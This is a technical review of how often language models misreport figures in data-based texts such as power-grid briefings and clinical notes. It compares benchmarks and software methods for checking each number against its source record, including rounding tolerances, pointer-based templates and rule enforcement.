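The two papers mostly agree, as expected given how much material they share. The one real exception is that inconsistency rose with model size on two of the datasets, which cover restaurants and video games, when the software always favoured the most likely tokens instead of drawing them at random. The researchers suggest that large models may overfit such narrow material, or that likely tokens may reproduce errors in the training data. Engineers often choose that setting for repeatable output, so the exception is worth testing on operational data.

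Neither paper provides much evidence about control-room briefings. Texts in four of the 2025 paper's datasets average 14 to 34 words, and the models had extra training on each dataset. A 13-billion-parameter model was small even when the papers appeared. The scores aren't error rates, so the 2024 paper's best result of 0.57 out of 1 on one metric does not mean that 43% of the statements were false.

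### Grid questions without a calculator

The most recent figures from the electricity sector come from *PS-HalluBench* (November 2026). Chowdhury, Rahman and Li wrote 200 questions about power systems by hand and put them to ten models. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them, and agreed on 97.85%. Across all ten models, 39.35% of the answers were correct. GPT-5.4 did best, with 73.5% correct.

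| Type of question (40 of each) | All ten models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a quantity or find the best decision | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| Identify how the network is connected | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Find violated operating limits | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| Notice whether a premise is false | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Notice whether the information is sufficient | 58.75% | 87.5% |

Most of the benchmark doesn't test reporting, so this result doesn't mean that AI gets 60% of grid figures wrong. A typical calculation question gives the details of a ten-junction network and asks for the best place to connect a generator. The models had no solver, no search and no way to run code. Finding violated limits can also require a full calculation of the network's electrical state. A solver would do these calculations in systems like those Rojas and colleagues describe. Both a solver and verified network data improved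 GPT-5.4's results in follow-up experiments.

The overall average also reflects small models more than good ones, because six of the ten have roughly 12 billion parameters or fewer. Each model answered each question once. With 40 questions per type, a single model's score on one type has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points when the score is near 50%.

The questions about missing information come closest to a reporting task. One describes a power line without losses, gives the end voltages as 1.00 and 1.01, and asks which way active power flows. The direction depends on the angle between the two voltages, which the question omits, so the right response is to decline. The ten models responded correctly 41.4% of the time on the 21 unanswerable questions, compared with 77.9% on the 19 answerable ones. "Reserve is adequate" in the example briefing shows the same weakness. Chowdhury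 and colleagues didn't tell the models to watch for gaps, though a well-built reporting system would.

### Tables, finance and supplied documents

Models' error rates on financial data depend heavily on the task. *FinVerBench* (2026) cites results from FAITH, a 2025 finance benchmark on which top models scored 95.6% when they only had to look up a value, but near 0% on calculations with several variables.

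Even the lookup score, in the mid-90s, is far too low for a document full of numbers. If a briefing had 30 copied figures and each had an independent 4.4% chance of being wrong, 74% of such briefings would contain at least one mistake. The real share could be much lower, because a benchmark question may well be harder than reading one row of a tidy plan.

Other benchmarks score whole responses based on supplied material. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, a language model that Vectara uses to judge other models' answers, guided by human-marked examples of hallucinations. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents found by a search. The test covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from data. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74%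 for Qwen2.5-72B. It gives one overall rate per model, with no separate rate for text written from data, the part most like an operational report.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* describes a Google benchmark suite from December 2025. In one of the suite's tests, called Grounding, the response has to stay within a supplied document. Three models appear in both sets of results.

| Model | FaithJudge: hallucination rate | FACTS Grounding: accuracy |
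|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.26% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.65% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.94% | 45.6% |

GPT-4.1 fails about one response in eight on the first test and more than half on the second. The tests use different documents, tasks and judges, so neither result is a general hallucination rate for GPT-4.1. Longer responses are also more likely to fail. If each response makes 20 independent claims and one wrong claim fails the whole response, a model that gets 1.8% of claims wrong will fail on about 30% of its responses.

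Newer models are not reliably better at grounding. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall score on the FACTS suite, but it scored 69.0% on Grounding, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall rank is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model to write briefings. On Grounding, GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, and OpenAI's o3, the best of the four models in the OptiChat tests, scored 36.2%.

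### What clinicians found in draft notes

The largest human counts of unsupported statements in professional text come from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. They recruited 50 doctors, and two of them checked each note by comparing every sentence with the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

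Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. They also found 1,712 omissions, or 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and classed 286 as major.

Notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, so omissions were nine times as common. The omission rate (3.45%) is only a little over twice the hallucination rate (1.47%) because it is a share of transcript sentences, while the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences.

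The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments, each with 25 notes. The experiments differed mainly in their prompts and the steps around them, and three of the experiments show how much these differences mattered.

| Experiment | How the model wrote the note | Hallucinations in 25 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | From a structured prompt | 9 |
| 5 | By first extracting a list of facts from the transcript | 54 |
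| 11 | Into fixed fields, with detailed rules on style | 3 |

Experiment 5 produced 28% of all the hallucinations in less than 6% of the notes. This is strong evidence against treating errors as independent, because a design decision can make the same model 18 times worse. The extra step of breaking the source into separate facts was meant to help, but it gives the model another chance to get each fact wrong, as in the grid study where models extracted network files into a graph.

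The average also isn't purely a rate for first drafts, because clinicians wrote the notes in one experiment and a second call to the model revised the text in two others. The team was working on prompts for its own product, too. Most importantly for operational reports, the doctors judged sentences and did not count wrong numbers separately. The largest groups of hallucinations were inventions (43%) and negations (30%), in which the note contradicted what someone had said.

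Newer studies check fewer sentences and mostly find higher rates. In *CARE* (2026), which proposes a safety check for medical summaries, two clinicians labelled the same sentences. In one dataset of 465 sentences, they marked 32 and 28 as hallucinated (7% and 6%). In another of 228 sentences, they marked 12 and 6 (5% and 3%). They often disagreed about which sentences were hallucinated. In the second dataset, they flagged 14 different sentences between them, but both flagged only four of these. When experts disagree this much, a difference between 3% and 5% may reflect who did the labelling. Reviewers should agree more easily on numbers than on clinical judgements, at least where the source record contains the exact value.

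People make mistakes in these documents too, so a model's error rate should be compared with a human one. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work that found one error and four omissions per human-written note, and GPT-4 compares well with that. *CuraView* (2026) cites a comparison of hospital discharge summaries in which model-written summaries had more errors than physician-written ones (2.91 versus 1.82 per summary). It also argues that rates for clinical notes, discharge summaries, radiology reports and answers to medical questions are not directly comparable. That seems right, and it applies even more to comparing a clinical note with an outage summary.

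Among medical tasks, summarizing calls about emergency patient transfers is probably the closest to summarizing a control-room log. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* tested summaries of 31 calls about patients with a serious type of heart attack. Raters mentioned misreported vital signs only once. Timing errors were more common. Two of the 31 summaries listed events in the wrong order, and several times a summary stated that the patient had received a drug when the referring doctor had said it was being considered or was ready to give. A grid briefing could similarly report a planned switching operation as completed, even with every number correct.

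Other recent studies also found, as Asgari and colleagues did, that models leave things out more often than they make things up. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 comments and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Still, one summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate". In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, a newer and larger model did significantly better than an older one, partly because its longer notes left less out. Longer notes also contained more false additions, though these were a small share of all errors. An operator who asks for a fuller briefing may face the same trade-off.

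### How far this applies to the models of late 2026

The evidence is weakest for the models that a utility would buy today. The largest clinical count used a version of GPT-4 from 2023. The work on model size covers only models of up to 13 billion parameters. PS-HalluBench tested GPT-5.4, which is fairly recent but no longer OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-5.4 had no tools in that test, and most of the tasks were harder than describing supplied data. The FACTS scores are a year old.

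Newer models are much better at mathematics, so wrong totals should be less common than these studies suggest. It is less clear that they have improved at copying or at sticking to a supplied document, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor. No one seems to have measured how many figures per thousand are wrong when a late-2026 model writes a briefing from a table of plans or outages, so any precise rate for that task is an extrapolation.

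A control room could measure its own error rate, but this would take many checks. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one figure in 1,000 is wrong, someone would have to compare about 3,000 figures with their source records and find no errors, assuming errors are independent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 30 figures a night, that takes 100 nights, and the count has to start again if the vendor changes the model or someone rewrites the prompt during that time.

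## How can software match figures to source records?

A computer can easily compare 3,000 figures with their records, which would be tedious for a person. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) timed a program that checks explanations of credit card recommendations, and it typically needed about nine millionths of a second for an explanation with 14 claims. Deciding which record each figure should match is the difficult part.

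The crudest method searches for the number anywhere in the data, without deciding which record it should match. In the example briefing, this catches the miscopied 58 MW. But it misses the wrong-record error, because 85 is in the plan, and it would flag the correct total of 205 MW, which doesn't appear in the data.

The search misses more wrong figures as the data grow, because a wrong figure is more likely to match some value by chance. If 500 units have random whole-number outputs between 1 and 500 MW, a wrong whole number in that range has a 63% chance of matching at least one of them (1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

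*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a number can appear in the source files without supporting the claim it is used for. The researchers studied papers that AI agents had written about their own computer experiments. They traced 211 reported results to the agents' files by hand and found no proper support for 53. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. In one paper, a standard deviation was reported as an average error, and in another, a "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. A search for the value anywhere in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

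Wrong-record errors may be less dominant in a briefing based on one tidy plan than in an agent's working folder, which can hold thousands of results. But current models also make them with tidy data. In a test from *NumTrace* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered a question about the shares held by the Point72 investment group with "256", a number copied exactly from one member's row. The group's total was 2,854,645.

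### The steps of a full check

A better check has seven steps:

1. Find every figure in the text, including times, percentages and numbers in words.
2. Identify the entity, quantity, unit and time that each figure describes.
3. Normalise the text and the data, which means converting them to a common form, so that "0.12 GW" and "120 MW" become the same value.
4. Find the record for that entity, quantity and time.
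5. If no record holds the quantity, recalculate it from the records that do exist.
6. Compare the two values under a tolerance chosen in advance.
7. If they disagree, or no record fits, then warn the reader, correct the figure or withhold it.

The table applies the simple search and the full check to errors 1 to 4 and to two correct derived figures.

| Statement | Search for the value anywhere | Full check |
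|---|---|---|
| Unit B runs at 58 MW | Flag: no record contains 58 | Flag: Unit B's record gives 85 MW |
| Unit A runs at 85 MW | Pass: Unit B's record contains 85 | Flag: Unit A's record gives 120 MW |
| Units A and B supply 215 MW together | Flag: no record contains 215 | Flag: 120 + 85 = 205 MW |
| Battery C delivers 80 MW | Flag: no record contains 80 | Flag: the battery's power is 40 MW |
| Units A and B supply 205 MW together (correct) | Flag: no record contains 205 | Pass: 120 + 85 = 205 MW |
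| Battery C delivers 80 MWh (correct) | Flag: no record contains 80 | Pass: 40 MW × 2 h = 80 MWh |

The simple search gets three of the six right, and even then for a poor reason, since it would flag any total at all.

Each step can go wrong on real text, starting with finding the figures. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system in which the model tags every sentence that contains a number with the log line the number came from. A program then checks the number against that line, and 627 of 639 numbers passed. At most four of the 12 failures were real mismatches. Most of the others came from text such as the "80GB" in a description of a graphics card, or a subscript that the program read as −1. In a briefing, the 4 in "Line L4" could cause the same problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues avoid many such cases by ignoring whole numbers, but that would exclude almost every figure in the example plan.

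Normalising causes a surprising number of false alarms. Gupta's program compares numbers as text, so it rejects "2400.0" when the data contain "2400.00". Signs need care too. *EpiNarrate* (2026), which covers summaries of epidemic projections, allows "a 16.6% reduction" for a recorded change of −16.6%. A program that ignored minus signs would also accept "a 16.6% increase".

To check a derived figure, software needs the calculation that the sentence implies. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses 47 formula templates for financial quantities such as gross margin. Its system picks a template, takes the inputs from table cells and recalculates the result. *T2R-bench* (2025), a benchmark for reports based on industrial tables, uses three code-writing language models, which answer questions about the numbers in a report by running calculations on the table. In *EpiNarrate*, the summarizing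 model has to list the rows, values and arithmetic behind each bullet point before writing it. Software removes these notes from the summary and keeps them as a log, so a checker doesn't have to guess the formula.

Trying every possible calculation until one fits would not work, because a wrong total would pass by coincidence, just as a wrong value does in the simple search. With 500 records there are 124,750 pairs, and if the outputs are whole numbers up to 500 MW, nearly any plausible total is the sum of some pair.

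### How close is close enough?

A report rarely repeats a number to the last decimal place, so the checker needs a rule for acceptable rounding. Alfaqeeh and colleagues and *NumTrace* both allow half a unit in the last digit that the text gives:

|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Software can allow for rounding by accepting a record that differs from the number in the text by up to half a unit in the last digit shown. For example, "85 MW" matches any record from 84.5 to 85.5 MW, while "85.0 MW" matches only 84.95 to 85.05 MW. *NumTrace* doubles the allowance if the text has a word such as "about".

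Other checkers set their tolerance as a percentage. Guo and colleagues accept recalculated figures within 0.5%, and *ScientistOne* accepts numbers within 5%. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts a result within 5% as reproduced and one within 10% as close. A wide margin makes sense for reproducing results, because a repeated analysis may give a slightly different answer, but a copied value should match its source.

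A 5% margin would be dangerous on a power grid. If the frequency falls to 49.2 hertz and the briefing says 50, the difference is only 1.6%, so a 5% rule accepts the wrong figure. The half-unit rule and the 0.5% rule both reject it.

Even a 0.5% tolerance can be too loose for a large total. On a system supplying 20,000 MW, it allows an error of 100 MW, so a total that left out Unit B's 85 MW would pass. A percentage rule also fails when the recorded value is zero, because the calculation divides by it. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* requires the other value to be zero too in this case, unless rounding explains the difference.

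A correctly rounded figure can also hide a breached limit. A line loaded to 100.4% of its limit is overloaded, but its loading rounds to 100%. A checker for control rooms should therefore test whether the rounded figure and the recorded value fall on the same side of any operating limit. It should also recalculate totals from unrounded values. If Units A and B run at 120.4 and 85.4 MW, their total is 205.8 MW, so a briefing can correctly give 120, 85 and a total of 206, even though 120 and 85 add up to 205.

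### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio, a researcher at the World Bank, avoids much of the guessing by having the model state which record each number comes from. In his Proof-Carrying Numbers protocol, the data tool returns each record as a "claim" with seven parts:

⟨identifier, indicator, entity, time, value, unit, metadata⟩

Unit B's record could become ⟨c2, output, Unit B, from 06:00, 85, MW, plan version 3⟩. When the model writes 85, it has to wrap the number in a tag that contains the identifier c2. The program that displays the text then looks up c2 and compares the values. With v for the number in the text, converted to the claim's unit, and r for the value in the claim, the protocol offers four rules:

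- Exact: v = r.
- Rounded: v and r are equal after rounding both to d decimal places.
- Alias: v × s = r for a permitted scale s, such as 1,000 for "thousand".
- Tolerance: |v − r| ≤ max(δ, ρ × |r|), and the text includes a qualifier such as "about".

In the tolerance rule, δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a proportion. If δ is 1 MW and ρ is 2%, the margin around Unit A's 120 MW is 2.4 MW, the larger of 1 MW and 2% of 120 MW. "About 118 MW" therefore passes, but "118 MW" fails because it lacks the qualifier.

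Each application or data provider chooses which matching rules to allow. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses and a match to one decimal place for economic growth. Stricter rules can only reduce the set of numbers that pass.

The display program labels each number "verified" if it has a tag and passes the check, "flagged" if it has a tag and fails, and "bare" if it has no tag. Verified numbers get a visible mark. The model cannot fake a verified label by writing a tick or the word "verified", because the display program assigns the labels.

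Solatorio proves that every verified number matches a claim under the chosen policy, since the program marks a number as verified only after finding such a match. This guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the sentence. Suppose the model writes "Unit A runs at 85 MW" and tags the 85 with c2, a claim about Unit B whose value is also 85. The program marks the number as verified because the values match. The claim includes Unit B's name, and a reader who hovers over the mark may see it, but none of the four rules compares that name with the sentence.

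Solatorio's introduction treats a model's figure of 6% for Philippine growth as a hallucination when the official figure is 5.7%. He later shows, however, that a tagged 6 passes against 5.7 under the rounding rule if the policy allows rounding to whole numbers. A tagged 6.4 would also pass, because the rule rounds both values. The half-unit rule handles this better, as it accepts "6" for 5.7 but rejects "6.0" and "6.4". The paper's sample program is too strict. It uses the exact rule, so it puts a warning on the harmlessly rounded growth figure of 5.69%.

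Totals are another gap, because neither 205 nor 215 has its own claim. Both would normally be left unmarked, and Solatorio leaves derived figures to future work. The protocol also depends on the model tagging its numbers. Solatorio writes that early experiments showed reasonable tagging rates but gives no figures, so we don't yet know how much of a briefing would be marked.

### Using the words around a number

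A checker that receives untagged text has to find the right record from the context. The program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues takes the 160 characters around a number, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then looks at every entry in the agent's files with a matching value and scores how many words the entry's label shares with that context:

score = shared words ÷ (√(words in either) × √(words in the context))

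An entry needs a score of at least 0.12. The program also repeats the search with ten nearby "decoy" values and certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than all of them. This reduces false matches in dense tables, where almost any number could be matched to a plausible label.

In one paper, an encoder's result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, and that match scored 0.11, so the program correctly refused to certify the number. Another paper gave an entropy of 0.8749. The program certified this figure because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", a match that scored 0.38.

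The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and the researchers' own labels supported 78 of those 85 (92%). It excluded real values from the wrong experiment mainly through the word score. For values that were wrong by construction, the decoy test cut the share that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The program certifies only about a third of the numbers that have proper support. It can miss a match when a sentence contains several numbers, which dilutes the word overlap, or when a log line with a generic label outscores the right entry. In the two samples, 57% and 72% of the numbers that the program did not certify were traceable. "Not verified" therefore does not mean "false", and a control room that deleted every uncertified figure would delete mostly correct ones.

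Word overlap also has a specific weakness when names are similar. Take the line "Unit A output 85 MW" and a record with the words "Unit B output MW". They share three words, there are five different words in all, and the context has four, so the score is 3 ÷ (√5 × √4) ≈ 0.67. That is far above the threshold, and none of the decoys from 75 to 95 appears in the plan, so the formula would certify the wrong-record error. (The published program would skip 85 because it is a whole number.)

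Grid plans have fixed fields for the unit's name and the time, so a program can require an exact match on both instead of accepting a similar label. This should also let it verify far more than a third of the figures, if it can extract the entity and time from the sentence. Briefings often omit the time because an earlier sentence gave it, and I expect this to cause most of the remaining failures.

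### What the measured accuracy means for a briefing

For a checker that flags errors, precision is the share of flagged figures that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong figures that it flags. For a checker that certifies correct figures, such as Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program, precision is the share of certified figures that are correct, and recall is the share of correct figures that it certifies. The results in the table therefore fall into two groups.

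| Checker | What it picks out | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues, value anywhere | Supported numbers | 74% | 100% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues, words and decoys | Supported numbers | 89% | 54% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | Supported numbers | 89% | 97% |
| Guo and colleagues | Unsupported financial claims | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Chemistry study, program | Wrong molecular formulas | 51% | 92% |
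| Chemistry study, language model | Wrong molecular formulas | 86% | 71% |

The first three rows cover the 129 results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning. The 54% is higher than the "third" above because they sampled extra numbers that the program had certified. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognized almost every supported number, but across the full set it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were supported.

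In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a program found more errors than a language model did, but about half of its alarms were false. One practical advantage of the program was that it returned the correct reference value with each alarm.

Guo and colleagues' system is the closest of these to the seven-step check because it extracts the value, unit, period and entity and recalculates derived figures. A small language model makes the final decision, so the check is not purely mechanical. The precision and recall appear to measure agreement with labels from GPT-4o. The combined score was nearly the same against human labels on 200 examples (90.8% instead of 91.4%). Recall fell to 71.4% for wrong values within 5% of the truth, a range that would include many miscopied digits. Hedged wording such as "approximately" caused 52% of the false alarms, and figures that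 companies later restated caused 31%.

A checker's high precision on a benchmark does not carry over to briefings with few errors. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong figures and wrongly flags 6% of correct ones, roughly the rates that Guo and colleagues report. In 100 briefings containing 3,000 figures, 30 of them wrong, it would catch 27 errors and raise about 178 false alarms, so 87% of its alarms would be false. In Guo and colleagues' test data, 19.7% of numerical claims and 28.4% of calculated ones were hallucinated, so real errors made up a far larger share of the alarms. For a nightly briefing, cutting the false alarm rate matters more than catching the last few per cent of errors. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the checker would raise about three false alarms in those 100 briefings.

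### Warning, rewriting and blocking

Shamseldein's grid-connection assistant warns users when an answer may contain unsupported figures. After the model writes its answer, a program looks for patterns such as a number followed by "MW" or the words "capacity is" followed by a number. It ignores a match if the surrounding 150 characters contain a safe phrase, such as a reference to a published standard. If any other match remains, it adds a note advising the user to request a simulation.

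But the program warns only if the model has not called an analytical tool during that turn of the conversation. It never compares the number with a simulation result, so a single call exempts every number in the answer. The paper's pseudocode sets this exemption after any tool call, although according to the text, calls such as listing the available simulators do not count. Under either rule, if the assistant had run a simulation and then written the example briefing, all four numerical errors would have passed. The program can catch an invented figure like the 127 MW, which the model gave without running the simulator, but not a miscopied result. Shamseldein acknowledges that it doesn't trace individual numbers and may miss unusual phrasing.

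Gupta's program checks the claims a language model makes when explaining an optimizer's result. The model has to list the entities, numbers and evidence behind each claim, and the program checks these against lists of permitted values. It also checks that the claim cites the right type of evidence. If a claim fails, the program sends it back to the model once with an error message. The reader sees only the claims that pass.

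This design can miss two kinds of error. It checks only that a number appears somewhere in the evidence, so "Unit A, 85" would pass even if 85 belonged to another unit, because both items are on the permitted lists. It also doesn't check numbers that the model includes in its prose but doesn't list.

Removing claims also turns errors into omissions. One round of repair raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's claims that passed from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the average number of accepted claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67. With GPT-4o-mini, 24.7% of explanations had no accepted claims left after repair. Most rejections did not involve wrong numbers. All 841 of Sonnet's failed claims after repair cited the wrong type of evidence, and only one also had a number error.

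Rewriting keeps more of the text but can introduce new mistakes. Guo and colleagues examined 300 claims that their system had rewritten and found that 93.2% were faithful to the source and 4.1% contained a new error. The software therefore needs to check rewritten figures again.

The best evidence for blocking comes from robotics. In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) had a language model plan missions in which a drone finds a victim and a rover drives to the spot. They ran 20 simulated scenarios, eight with deliberate faults such as an unavailable robot or a corrupted position, then repeated the design for a humanoid and a four-legged robot, using software stand-ins for the hardware.

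In the table, "skill grounding" is the share of planned steps that used a real robot skill with valid settings. "False dispatch" is the share of steps that the system sent to a robot even though they were invalid.

| Setup | Drone and rover: skill grounding | Drone and rover: false dispatch | Humanoid and quadruped: skill grounding | Humanoid and quadruped: false dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 51% | 53% | 9% | 94% |
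| Skills and locations in the prompt | 96% | 23% | 91% | 29% |
| Workflow rules in the prompt as well | 96% | 23% | 97% | 26% |
| Same prompt, and software enforces the rules | 96% | 0% | 97% | 0% |

In the drone test, better information cut false dispatches by more than half, and adding the rules to the prompt did not reduce them further. Only enforcement brought them to zero. To rule out differences between plans as the cause, the researchers also ran identical plans for the humanoid and quadruped with and without enforcement. Nine of 35 steps were false dispatches without enforcement, and none were with it.

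In the drone test without enforcement, the system dispatched all eight faulty steps, and six made a robot move. When the drone's position report was corrupted, the model could take an approximate position from the surrounding text and send the rover there. With enforcement, the software looked up the position itself at the moment of dispatch, found no valid value and refused to send the rover.

The zero result is limited because there were so few steps that the 95% confidence intervals run up to 8% and 10%, and because the faults were ones that the rules could detect. Giving the planner more information also made some errors harder to spot. When asked to take a cube to a "rooftop helipad" that did not exist, the planner with the full prompt chose a real location called "dropoff" instead. This resembles a wrong-record error, and checking that the location exists would not catch it. Liu and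 colleagues needed a separate rule that forbids replacing a destination the user has named.

The experiment compares prompt instructions with software enforcement, but none of the setups showed a warning to a person, so it doesn't measure how much safer blocking is than warning. Blocking is riskier in a briefing than in a robot mission, because a false alarm could hide a correct and urgent figure. It makes most sense where a number goes straight into a command, such as a new output level for Unit B. In text for a person, a checker that has found the record can show "85 MW in plan" beside the disputed 58, which is more useful than a general warning or leaving the figure out.

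### Checking against an old plan

Suppose the model drafts the briefing at 05:00, and at 05:40 a planner cuts Unit B from 85 to 70 MW. The checker will pass "85 MW" if it uses the copy of the plan that the model read, but flag it if it uses the current plan.

*ChurnBench* (2026) defines a freshness error as an answer that is wrong according to the current data but right according to the data at the time the system retrieved them. An answer that is wrong at both times is a reasoning error. A control room that keeps both versions of the data can therefore tell whether to refresh its data more often or look for a fault in the model.

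If a system keeps old versions of a record, it may retrieve the wrong one. Many systems find records by their similarity to the question, and two versions of the same fact are about equally similar to it. In *StaleBench* (2026), this kind of search returned the outdated version 53% of the time on real facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Sorting the best matches by date puts the newer version first, though the old one may still appear in the results.

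A link to a source record does not show whether that record is still current. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies cases in which a stored note correctly cites its original record, but a newer one has replaced that record. The system finds the correction only if it checks the source again. For a briefing, that means repeating the check shortly before delivery, not just after the model finishes writing.

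A derived figure goes out of date when its inputs change. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes software that records which items depend on which others. When an item changes, the software flags for rechecking all the items that depend directly on it, without calling a language model. In the example, if Unit B were cut to 70 MW, the software would flag the total of 205 MW, which should now be 190 MW.

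If Unit B breaks down and nobody updates the plan, none of these methods will reveal it; only a comparison with live measurements can. These methods also miss errors in the records themselves. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) reports a coating thickness recorded as 319.4 metres, with an uncertainty of 15.3. The software had a rule for suspicious uncertainties, but 15.3 is reasonable for 319.4 whatever the unit, so the entry passed. Its designers concluded that each quantity also needs a plausible minimum and maximum.

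Rojas and colleagues likewise separate checks that a solution respects physical and operating limits from checks that the report matches the solution. A briefing that accurately repeats a plan with an overloaded line should pass the matching check and fail the limit check. Limit checks can also miss errors. A maximum output for Unit B would catch a record of 850 MW but not one of 58 MW, which the unit might well produce.

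## Can the model be kept from writing numbers at all?

A program that checks finished text has to work out which record each figure came from, and it will sometimes guess wrong. Engineers can avoid that problem by never letting the model write a figure. Ordinary software instead copies each value from the data into the text, so 85 MW in the plan doesn't become 58 MW in the report. The model may still choose which values appear and write the words around them.

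### Fixed templates

The simplest version uses no language model. A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "{name} runs at {output} MW from {start}", and a program fills the gaps from each row of the plan. Software has produced reports this way since at least the early 1980s. For the example plan, a template would give Unit B's output correctly every night. With a rule to list every line above 90% of its limit, the report would always include line L4. It would not claim that reserve is adequate, because no rule produces that sentence.

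Researchers still use templates when the text must match the data exactly. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) used templates rather than a model to turn 1,132 scheduling problems into plain language, to preserve every constraint. They varied the wording by writing several templates for the same constraint and shuffling the order.

Templates make reports less flexible. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* that careful templates can rule out hallucinations, but take a lot of manual work, suit only one domain and may sound robotic. Templates also can't summarize the free-text notes on an outage request or answer a question that nobody foresaw.

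Mylonas and colleagues measured part of this drawback in their assistant for the Greek grid. They replaced the language model with fixed rules that matched each request to a tool. Software wrote the figures in both versions. The rules completed 144 of 186 ordinary tasks (77.4%), and the language model completed 172 (92.5%). The rules failed all 36 runs that needed two tools in sequence. In the other six failures, they treated a request about wind power as one about solar.

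Language models can now do much of the manual work of writing the rules. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had a team of LLM agents design, write and test a program that turns short facts, such as (Chopin, birth year, 1810), into sentences. The finished program runs without a language model. Six language-technology experts judged 100 texts from this program and from two neural systems.

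| Share of texts with | Program written by GPT-4.1 agents | Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | BART, trained on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Minor hallucinations, such as a misspelled name | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Omissions | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Clumsy or ungrammatical wording | 19% | 22% | 20% |

Zero errors in 100 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The texts are also much shorter than a briefing, and both comparison systems are much less capable than the models of late 2026. On other test data, the programs sometimes failed because the dates came in a different format. A control room could have the same problem whenever a supplier changes a file's format.

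Rules can also be wrong. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), a program written by a language model made fewer minor errors than a prompted model but more major ones. A bad rule repeats its error in every report it applies to, but a programmer only has to fix it once. Lango and Dušek asked two software engineers to fix the omissions in their program's output. The engineers succeeded every time, almost always in less than five minutes.

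### Pointers in place of values

SymGen, the method that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a language model write a new template for each report. The model receives data with named fields and writes a symbolic reference, a pointer to a field, wherever a value belongs. For the example plan, it might write:

Unit B runs at {unit_b.output} MW from {unit_b.start}.

Software fills in the values, and the reader sees "Unit B runs at 85 MW from 06:00". In Proof-Carrying Numbers, by contrast, the model writes the number and a program compares it with the record.

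The model can still point to the wrong field. The researchers checked the references in 20 basketball reports by hand and found that GPT-3.5 chose the right field for 99.77% of its references and GPT-4 for 99.52%. They also tried adding references afterwards by searching the text for each value in the data, but only 35.40% and 46.10% of those references were right. A basketball table has many identical small numbers, so a search for "4" finds rebounds, assists and fouls by different players. SymGen doesn't need this search because the model records the field as it writes the sentence.

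These models are old, and newer ones probably do better. But even when 99.5% of references are correct, the errors add up over a briefing. If a briefing has 30 references and errors are independent, 13% of briefings would contain at least one wrong reference at GPT-4's rate (1 − 0.9952³⁰ ≈ 0.13), and 7% at GPT-3.5's. Most of the wrong references would be wrong-record errors, which put a real value beside the wrong name. A few would be harmless because the wrong field happens to hold the same value.

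The accuracy figures also cover only the references that the models wrote. SymGen prompts the model to write references, but no software stops it from typing a number directly, and such a number has no reference to check.

### Typed facts on the Greek grid

Mylonas and colleagues enforce this restriction in an assistant that answers questions about a model of the Greek transmission network with 35 junctions and 46 lines. The assistant uses measurements from European and Greek grid data and a weather service. A program they call the governance layer sits between the language model and the grid tools. The language model can only ask for a tool or submit an answer, and both pass through this layer.

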